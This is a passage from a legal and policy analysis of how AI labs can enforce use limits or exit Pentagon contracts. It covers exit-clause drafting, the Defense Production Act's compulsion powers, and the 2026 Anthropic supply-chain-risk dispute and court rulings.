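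The contract may limit OpenAI's power to block requests through its safety stack. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful request, since the department has a right to use the models for all lawful purposes and OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters. The published text does not settle this. Altman has told staff he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he is relying more on the quality of the product than on a clear legal right.

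Defense and intelligence agencies used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, and Anthropic had far less control over it than over its commercial service. Judge Lin described the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to a prime contractor, and the department and outside cloud providers test it and decide whether to approve it. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or read the prompts. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic never sees the scores. The court called the ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans "a purely contractual limit".

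The evidence for this came from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a strong interest in showing that it could not sabotage the military's systems. But the government, which had an equally strong interest in proving that it could, did not rebut the evidence. The finding is therefore more reliable than earlier accounts, such as thezvi's in March, which said that Claude Gov's filters could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries.

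Anthropic still had some leverage, because a deployed Claude model does not update itself. To improve it, Anthropic has to train and deliver a complete replacement. By withholding the next version, the company could leave the military with a model that still worked but fell further behind its competitors each month. In his January memo, Hegseth demanded new models within 30 days of release, which shows how much the department would dislike that. But old models remain useful for a long time, and withholding a new one would not stop a forbidden use of the old one.

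Whether Anthropic's safeguards applied to a government customer depended on which version of Claude the customer had bought. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

| | OpenAI, classified cloud | Google, classified Gemini | Anthropic, Claude Gov |
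|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Uses allowed by a special usage policy |
| Red lines in the contract | Mostly tied to existing law | "Should not be used for" | Ban on two uses |
| Control of safety settings | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which adjusts them on request | Fixed in the delivered model |
| Can the lab see forbidden use? | It says it can verify | Not known | No |
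| Can the lab shut off a running model? | Probably | Not known | No |

Anthropic had the firmest contractual ban but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI accepted weaker contract language but says it kept technical controls. If that is right, OpenAI's arrangement is better for stopping a single forbidden use, because a filter can block it immediately, whereas a lawsuit would take years. Anthropic's ban would be stronger in court, but the company would have to learn of a violation from someone else.

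### When an integrator stands in between

Much of Claude's military use went through other companies, so Anthropic relied on those companies' promises for that work. According to Lin's order, the department had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025, and these partners had agreed to the usage policy. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon mentions the terms of service in the company's contract with "our Prime contractor".

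When a lab supplies the government through an integrator, private commercial law governs the lab's exit right, which may be stronger as a result. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom require a vendor to keep working until a dispute ends. An integrator can write that duty into its contract with the lab, and the Pentagon's OT guidance tells officials to consider which terms a company should pass down to its suppliers. If the contract doesn't include that duty, the lab may be able to stop on whatever notice the licence allows.

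Suppose a lab's licence bans choosing targets without human approval, and an Army unit uses the integrator's product to do that. The integrator may have done nothing except sell the software. The lab can terminate only if the licence holds the integrator responsible for its customer's conduct, or allows termination without fault. If the lab does terminate, the integrator still owes the Army a working product and may have its own duty to proceed. An integrator that foresees this will ask the lab, before signing, to promise support for existing government orders until they expire. A lab that agrees gives up its right to exit those orders, which are the ones it is most likely to regret.

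Termination also has little effect on a model stored on someone else's machines. The lab would have to demand that the integrator delete its copy. If the government told the integrator to keep using it, the lab might try to sue for infringement. But federal law (28 U.S.C. 1498) generally limits a patent or copyright owner to a claim for money against the United States when a contractor infringes with the government's authorization. Even that claim would be uncertain, because courts have not settled how copyright applies to a model's weights.

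A lab that deals with the Pentagon both directly and through an integrator also has to keep the two contracts consistent. If it wins a strong exit clause from the Pentagon but grants the integrator an irrevocable licence, the military can keep using the model through the integrator. Tillipman writes more generally that a lab's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how its model is used in the field.

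### What a usable exit clause would need

The law on other transaction agreements (OTs) would allow a clause letting a lab leave over a red line. To be usable during a dispute, the clause would need at least the following terms.

- **A defined trigger.** The clause should describe the forbidden operation in words that do not depend on intent or on the government's view of the law. "Mass domestic surveillance" invites the arguments Carson made. A ban on running the model over location, browsing or financial records of more than 100 people in the United States without a court order would catch the Tulsa query, however the agency labelled it. The number is arbitrary, but both sides can count.
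- **Evidence.** The lab needs a way to learn of a violation and to prove it. In a hosted deployment, it could rely on logs. In a deployment like Claude Gov, it would need access to the risk scores, or an outside auditor with a security clearance. Engineers working inside military units may see misuse but cannot describe classified work to uncleared executives, so the clause should name cleared people on both sides who can receive a report. It should also protect the lab's right to ask. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about one operation among its reasons for distrusting the company.
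- **Notice.** The lab should have to state in writing which use it objects to, and to whom the notice goes. A short period, perhaps five working days, would give a senior official the chance to step in before the dispute hardens. The notice should also reserve the lab's rights, so that continuing to serve in the meantime does not count as accepting the breach.
- **A chance to cure.** Most violations will come from one office or one analyst, and the government should be able to end the matter by stopping the use and confirming that it has done so. Ten days would match the minimum that the FAR gives a contractor before a default termination. The clause should also limit how often the government can use this remedy, since an agency could otherwise break the ban every month and cure it every time.
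- **Suspension.** The lab should be able to block the disputed use at once, while the rest of the service continues. This matters more than the right to terminate, because a termination that takes effect in three months leaves the forbidden use running for three months. The clause has to state that it overrides both the grant of all lawful purposes and any duty to proceed. Without those words the lab would face the conflict that Tillipman found in OpenAI's terms.
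- **A wind-down period.** If the dispute ends in termination, the lab should keep supplying permitted uses for a fixed time while the customer moves to another model. Hegseth allowed up to six months when he ordered the department to drop Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of how long a military customer needs. A promise of this kind also answers the Pentagon's fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation.

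The Pentagon's guidance encourages officials to ask for repayment or software when a company leaves, so the clause would also need to state that an exit over a proven violation requires neither and is not a default. The lab would then need to repeat the clause in every integrator's licence and in any production contract that follows the prototype.

A lab that hosts its own model could do without some of these terms, since it already has logs and can block requests. It would still need the suspension language, because otherwise its filter could put it in breach of contract when it blocks a request. A lab that hands over the weights needs all the terms, and even then its right to suspend would depend on someone else agreeing to turn the model off. Such a lab is safest insisting on its red lines before delivery.

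## What the Defense Production Act could compel

Even a well-drafted exit clause binds the government only as a party to the contract. Separately, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to accept and perform a contract it does not want. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but the Pentagon never did, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). The limits of what he could lawfully have demanded are uncertain because courts have rarely interpreted the Act's broadest language.

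### In force until December 11

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress puts an expiry date on most of it and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It lapsed in October and November 2025, and short extensions then carried it to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, a one-sentence provision in a stopgap funding bill, changes that date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress does not appear to have passed a longer extension since.

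A lapse in the Act would give a lab limited relief. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but contracts that already carried a rating would keep it. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts with an existing rating. The Selective Service Act also lets the president place priority orders for the armed forces, and that power has no expiry date. However, it covers "articles or materials", an awkward fit for access to a model on a lab's servers. Congress could also renew the Defense Production Act, as it did after the last lapse before 2025, which ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the whole Gulf War.

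Congress has not limited the Act's use on AI. The main proposal is H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031 and let the president use its priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, but by mid-August no one had introduced a Senate version. In June, House members filed competing amendments to the annual defense bill. One contained limits like those in H.R. 7688 (House Rules Committee, 2026). Another, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would have extended the Act to 2031 without those limits.

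The emergency requirement would probably do little to constrain a president. Dozens of declared national emergencies are in force at any time, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. An agency would still have to connect its order to one of them, which would be easier if the order covered a model used in a war than one that sorts Americans' location records.

Only one proposal dealt directly with AI red lines. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, offered an amendment to bar agencies from retaliating against AI vendors that build in safeguards. It failed on a party-line committee vote, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). Even if it had passed, an agency could have argued that an order meeting a real military need was not retaliation.

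### The powers in Title I

The Act's compulsion powers are in Title I. Section 4511 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for the national defense ahead of their other work. To ensure that priority, he may also require any person capable of performing those contracts to accept them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on the conditions he thinks necessary. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government might be able to order a lab to train a model but could not order a particular researcher to stay and work on it.

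Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies regularly use the priority power to move to the front of a supplier's queue, including for software and IT services, but use the allocation power far less often. The government used allocation in the Korean War to divide copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories, and in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea.

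Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and impossible to obtain otherwise without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service presents this finding as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute does not require it for other uses. An order to one lab for one military customer would not need the finding, so the requirement gives labs little protection.

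The Act no longer lets the government seize property. Title II once did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Bannon's call to seize SpaceX under the Act therefore had no basis in its current text, and neither would a plan to seize a lab's weights.

Two other titles matter to AI mainly as leverage. Title III funds domestic production, and the Pentagon used it in 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in a rare earths company. The Pentagon could conceivably use Title III money to help a rival replace a lab that had left. Title VII lets the government collect information. President Biden relied on it in an order, since rescinded, that required AI developers to report on training, safety tests and model weights.

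### A rated order, step by step

A rated order is an ordinary purchase order with a priority rating attached. The Commerce Department runs the system and has authorized the Pentagon and a few other agencies to rate orders for approved programs. Most orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of unrated work. A DX rating puts an order ahead of DO orders too. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each rated order to include the rating, a signature, a statement that it is for national defense, and a specific delivery date, which cannot be "immediately".

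The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness can demand an answer within hours. The supplier's choices depend on section 700.13 of the rules:

- **It must accept** any rated order unless an exception applies, whatever other work it has already taken on. It may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it does for comparable unrated orders.
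- **It must reject** an order it cannot deliver on time, or one that would delay rated work it accepted earlier and that ranks at least as high. It then has to offer the earliest date it can meet. Commitments to ordinary customers are no excuse.
- **It may reject** an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. Two narrower exceptions cover private buyers who make the item themselves and orders that would break another Commerce rule.

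A lab may reject a rated order on the optional grounds "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Pentagon can place a rated order by itself, but it needs the Commerce Department to take away the lab's permission to refuse. This procedural hurdle is low when both departments answer to a president who wants the order to succeed.

An agency can also rate a contract the supplier has already signed. The supplier must give that work priority from the day it receives the amendment. If the amendment also significantly alters the delivery schedule, it counts as a new order, which the supplier can accept or reject under the usual rules. A prime contractor with a rated order must use rated orders to buy what it needs to fill it, and its suppliers must do the same. If the Army rated its order for Palantir's Maven Smart System, Palantir would have to send a rated order to the lab whose model it used.

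Wrongly refusing an order is a crime, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* sets the maximum penalty for a wilful violation at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. A general sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000, which is still trivial for a frontier lab, but executives could personally face prison. The Act also lets the government ask a court to order compliance, which in practice is the more serious threat. A company can ask Commerce for a hardship exception, but it normally has to comply while it waits, much as a federal contractor must under the duty to proceed.

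### Agent Orange and the cost of obeying

The Act protects the companies it compels from liability for complying. Under section 700.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company owes no damages for an act resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The statutory version of this protection does not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

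The protection is strongest against claims by a company's other customers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a jury verdict for an airline whose jets had arrived late because the manufacturer prioritized military work for the Vietnam War. The court allowed the defense even where officials had informally requested priority. A lab that slowed its commercial service to fill a Pentagon order could expect similar protection.

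*Hercules v. United States* (1996) shows the risk to other companies. In the 1960s the government used the Act to make chemical companies supply Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam, and dictated the formula. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the chemical. The companies settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and William T. Thompson, a smaller firm, paid about $3.1 million.

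Both companies then sued the government for reimbursement. They argued that the government had guaranteed them against such claims by prescribing the specifications, and had implicitly promised to cover their losses by compelling production. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two. It read the Act's liability section as providing "immunity, not indemnity". A company may raise compliance as a defense in court, but the government has not promised to pay if the company settles or loses.

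The ruling concerned who pays, and nobody in the case disputed the government's power to order the herbicide. A lab compelled to allow a use it forbids would still bear some of the consequences. People harmed abroad could sue in foreign courts, which need not apply the Act's defense. American plaintiffs could argue that a flaw in the model predated the order and so did not result from compliance. A lab that receives a rated order should ask for a written indemnity. Public Law 85-804, the statute behind the Pentagon's settlement with Litton, allows one for unusually hazardous risks.

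### Ordering the existing product

The government's legal authority is strongest if it orders a lab to supply a model the lab already sells, on the terms it already offers. The statute expressly lets the government require companies to accept contracts, agencies already assign priority ratings to software purchases, and Rozenshtein calls the authority to demand priority access well established. A lab that had said it no longer wanted the Pentagon as a customer would have no obvious exception to invoke, since it would still be providing the same service to its other customers.

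The lab could argue that the phrase "for the purpose of assuring such priority" lets the president force acceptance only to stop a company from putting other customers first. A lab that refuses on principle, with plenty of capacity to fill the order, would not be doing that. The government would answer that a lab serving banks and retailers while turning away the Army is plainly preferring other orders. The regulation supports the government's answer, because a company's duty to accept does not depend on whether it has competing orders.

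By default, the rule does not cover models that a lab uses internally and has never sold, which fall under the own-use exception, or products that a lab has withdrawn from every customer. A lab could therefore escape an order by leaving the market altogether, but it would have to give up its whole business to avoid selling to one buyer.

For a model the customer already holds, such as Claude Gov, the department would need the Act only to obtain the next version.

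### Ordering it without the use limits

The legal question is much closer if the Pentagon wants the same model without the lab's usage policy. The government can argue that removing a contract term doesn't change the product, since Claude has the same weights with or without a ban on mass surveillance. If the priority power is not enough, the government can turn to the allocation power, under which the president sets the conditions.

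The lab's best argument is the exception for regularly established terms. The permitted uses are part of what a customer buys with a software licence, so a buyer that rejects those limits is refusing the terms of sale, just as if it had refused the price. A lab could add that providing Claude without restrictions is a service it does not perform for any customer. The government would reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters like credit, price and delivery. No court has settled which reading is right.

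The lab's other contracts could decide this question, because the regulation protects only established terms and forbids discrimination among customers. A lab that imposes the same two bans on every buyer can show that it treats a rated order like any other, but it will struggle to describe those bans as its regular terms if it has already sold its model to one military customer for all lawful purposes. OpenAI and Google have weakened this defense by signing their current agreements, although OpenAI could still point to the limits in its contract.

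If a lab rejected the order on these grounds, Commerce could issue a directive removing the exception. The dispute would then depend on the statute, where the word "conditions" helps the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

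Commerce's allocation rules help a lab in two ways. Under section 700.30, Commerce's policy is to allocate only when supply is too short for priority orders to meet defense needs, or when using those orders would badly disrupt the economy. Software does not run short like this, although the servers that run it can. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* also forbids a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it used before the order, so a lab that kept its old usage policy would comply with that provision. Commerce can rewrite these rules, but a lab can hold the department to them until it does.

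A court would also consider how much power Congress meant to delegate. Under the major questions doctrine, judges should doubt claims of vast power based on ambiguous text, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it against the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim argue, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, that Congress passed the Act to mobilize industry in emergencies. The doctrine is less useful here than in the tariff case, because the purpose of Title I is to compel companies to supply the military. A court could more easily rule that the Act lets the government compel a company to supply its product but not override the licence terms.

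An order to supply a model without use limits would not remove the refusals that come from its training. An order to switch off a hosted model's classifiers falls between changing the contract terms and changing the product. The lab would have to change a setting but not develop anything new, and Google has agreed to make such adjustments for the Pentagon on request. A lab that already does this for some customers would have trouble claiming that it doesn't offer the service.

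### Ordering the lab to retrain the model

An order to remove safeguards from the model itself would be the most far-reaching. The lab would train the model further on requests it now refuses, paired with compliant answers, until it stopped refusing. This would produce a new set of weights that the lab had never sold.

The government can argue that the Act's text grants this power, because its definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining is development. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Act can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. In 2020 the Trump administration used the Act to order General Motors to produce ventilators. But the company had already begun preparing to make them with a ventilator manufacturer, so no court had to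 decide whether it could have refused.

However, the regulation lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Baker argues that if Congress wanted to compel companies to make unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly, and it did not. An order to retrain would also require decisions that a price and delivery date don't cover, such as which refusals to remove and how much worse the model may become at other tasks. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat to make a company redesign its safety architecture as probably the most expansive federal regulation of AI ever attempted. That is a reason to expect a court to demand clear authority from Congress.

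The closest dispute over compelled software involved Apple. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI wanted the company to help it get into locked iPhones, in one case by writing special software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI dropped its best-known case, in California, after it found another way into the phone. Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. As Rozenshtein points out, the Defense Production Act explicitly grants the power to compel production, so the government would start from a stronger position than it did against Apple.

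Apple also argued that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment, but no judge ruled on the question. The argument has some support. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes, and in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create websites expressing a message she rejected. A lab could claim that training a model to decline surveillance work expresses the lab's values, and that an order to reverse the training would compel it to express the opposite. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic choices about content as expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

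The government's best reply is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters on equal terms. The Court saw this as a rule about conduct, and the schools remained free to criticize the military. An order to supply an existing model without a usage policy looks similar, because the lab would not have to endorse anything. An order to retrain a model is closer to *303 Creative*, since the lab would have to create something new. But a judge who saw the weights as a tool rather than a message would probably uphold the order if it served an important military purpose and went no further than necessary.

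The government could try to avoid the problem by demanding the weights and altering them itself. That would remove the compelled-speech objection, since officials would write the training examples. But most frontier labs do not sell their weights to anyone, so the government would again be ordering something the labs do not supply. Where a lab has published a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and the government can retrain the model without using the Act, subject to the model's licence.

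### Challenging an order

Bullock expects a lab that thinks an order is unlawful to comply under protest, because refusal risks prosecution, and to immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant these within days, and the 15-day reply period gives the lab time to prepare its case.

The steel companies took a similar route in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later, on June 2, by six votes to three, that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

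Truman had not relied on the Defense Production Act, which then still contained procedures for taking property. His lawyers considered those procedures too cumbersome for the emergency. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, even in wartime. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

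A president who ordered a lab to keep supplying an existing model could claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, so *Youngstown* would not help the lab. The case would help if the government went beyond the Act, for example by taking a lab's weights without a contract. Congress let the seizure power lapse in 1953, and a court could treat that as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have it. Liccardo told his committee that the Pentagon had threatened to use Anthropic's software for six months without paying. Title I does not authorize that either, because it works through contracts and orders, and a supplier under a rated order can charge what it charges comparable customers.

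The administration may never need to test these arguments. Baker notes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. A lab's directors must weigh a doubtful defense against criminal penalties, and most companies would rather negotiate. But the Pentagon takes a risk too, because it now benefits from the vague limits of this power, and a loss in court would define them.

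### How the Act bears on the five exits

Any company can normally refuse to sign a government contract, and the Defense Production Act is the main exception. A rated order under the Act can require a lab to supply a product it already sells, even if the lab declined to do so by contract. A lab has the strongest grounds to refuse when the order involves terms it has never accepted from anyone or a model it has never offered.

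**Declining to renew** has the same weakness. OpenAI could let its prototype agreement expire at its possible end date in June 2027, and the Pentagon could place a rated order for the same service the next day. If the old agreement contained use limits, OpenAI would argue that they were its established terms and should carry over. Google faced no such order when it left Project Maven in 2019.

**Terminating for breach** becomes less certain. A material breach by the government can end the lab's duties under the contract, but the duty to accept rated orders comes from the statute and does not depend on the government's conduct. The Pentagon could respond to a valid termination with a new order. The lab's objection would be strongest if that order repeated the broken promise, because the lab could insist on the use ban as a regular term of sale and cite the breach as proof that the buyer was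 unwilling to meet it.

A rating under the Act changes a lab's position most when the lab suspends service. A lab that wrongly suspends service under an ordinary contract owes money. Under a rated contract, its executives could face prosecution if a court found the failure wilful. An honest belief that the government had breached first might defeat the criminal charge, but it would not prevent an injunction. The Pentagon could add a rating after a dispute began, so an unrated contract protects a lab only temporarily.

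**Switching the model off** exposes a lab to the same penalties and makes the violation easier to prove, since revoking an access key is deliberate and leaves a timestamp. It also invites the fastest response, because ordering a lab to restore a service that worked the day before is much simpler for a judge than supervising the building of a cruiser.

A filter that blocks only the use the lab forbids is legally safer for the lab than any full exit, provided the filter is part of the product it sells to everyone. The lab would be delivering what the government ordered on its usual terms. To remove the filter, the government would have to order the lab to change the product, and its authority to do that is more doubtful. A filter added only for the Pentagon, after the lab received the order, would look like the discrimination the rules forbid.

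## The 2026 test: Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

After Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines in February 2026, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk instead of invoking the Defense Production Act. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. OpenAI agreed to an "all lawful purposes" contract the same week, and Google accepted similar terms in April. The dispute is the closest thing to a natural experiment on red lines, because comparable companies faced much the same demand and one refused. The evidence is also unusually good because two courts examined the government's reasons, and Judge Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details the undisputed facts.

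### From contract talks to an ultimatum

For about two years, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's usage policy for military customers, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. During that time, it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it joined GSA in approving Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The files the government gave the court contain no supply chain concern about Anthropic dated before late February 2026.

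The disagreement began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. This was months before Hegseth's January memo made that standard a general rule. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

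From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contract language by email. Amodei wrote on January 15 that the proposed limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operations. He offered more than once to help move Claude out of the department's systems if officials decided they needed a different vendor.

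Michael and Amodei stayed polite in their emails as the argument became public, though both complained about the noise in the press. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave *The New York Times* an interview on the subject in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

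Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

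The two threats appear to contradict each other, since the Act is for suppliers the country needs and a designation is for suppliers it should avoid. They make more sense as two ways to end a vendor's control over how the military uses a product, either by forcing the vendor to drop its limits or by getting rid of the vendor. However, they do not fit the reason the government later gave in court, that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model, because it would not be sensible to compel a suspected saboteur to supply software to the military.

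Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. He added that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. He wrote that if the company was unhelpful during those months, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences", but he did not name a law.

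A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. But he said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

The government completed the paperwork afterwards. On March 2, the next business day, Michael finished a four-page memo that became the government's only analysis of the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". According to Quartz (2026), the government had never before used this label on an American company.

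The demand that Anthropic keep providing its services for six months is the part of the dispute most relevant to exit rights. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the department was calling the company a danger while insisting on its services. The government can reasonably answer that suddenly removing software from units that rely on it could do more harm than phasing it out. But a six-month phase-out seems inconsistent with the department's procedure. It notified Anthropic only after making its decision, which one of the two statutes it relied on allows only when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

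Hegseth's demand for six more months of work had no clear legal basis either. Anthropic already owed performance under its contracts while they ran. If the government terminated them, Anthropic would have owed no further service unless it signed a new agreement or received an order under the Defense Production Act. But Amodei had already offered to keep Claude available for as long as the department needed it, so no court had to decide whether Hegseth could compel the work. If a lab had responded to the same order by withdrawing at once, a court would have had to decide.

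### How far the removal went

Civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. Some agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, only suspended access while they waited for guidance.

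In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered military offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline fell at the start of September. Military contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations. The injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27 but left the Pentagon free to switch vendors by lawful means. The government complied and did not ask for an emergency stay. On April 8, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, so it stayed in force and the military could keep removing Claude.

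It is doubtful that the department had finished removing Claude by late August. Lin ruled on August 27, exactly six months after Hegseth's order, and referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" at the department. The government had also argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. The government's statement to a judge is better evidence on the contracts, but both accounts are consistent with a removal that had started and was still incomplete. The department removed Claude quickly where staff used it as an optional chatbot, but took longer where the military had built it into its systems.

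Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it gave national security customers substantial help at no charge. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA had begun deploying it, as had the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just excluded Anthropic.

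The government did not explain this to Lin. It could fairly have argued that a model for finding software flaws, which specialists test and control, poses less risk than one used in military operations. But the March designation covered all of Anthropic's products and services, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted.

### Two statutes and two designations

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Both require him to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Differences between the statutes help explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

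| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the agency may do | Exclude a supplier from Pentagon national security systems | Bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts |
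| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a globalized technology industry exposed military networks to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to civilian agencies too.

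Neither statute lets the secretary bar military contractors from doing any business with a company. The government's lawyers conceded this and did not defend that part of Hegseth's order, though they refused to agree to an injunction against it.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove it would have done the same things even without those statements.

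Much of the evidence came from Michael's memo. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he and Trump announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the legal findings. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of the company.

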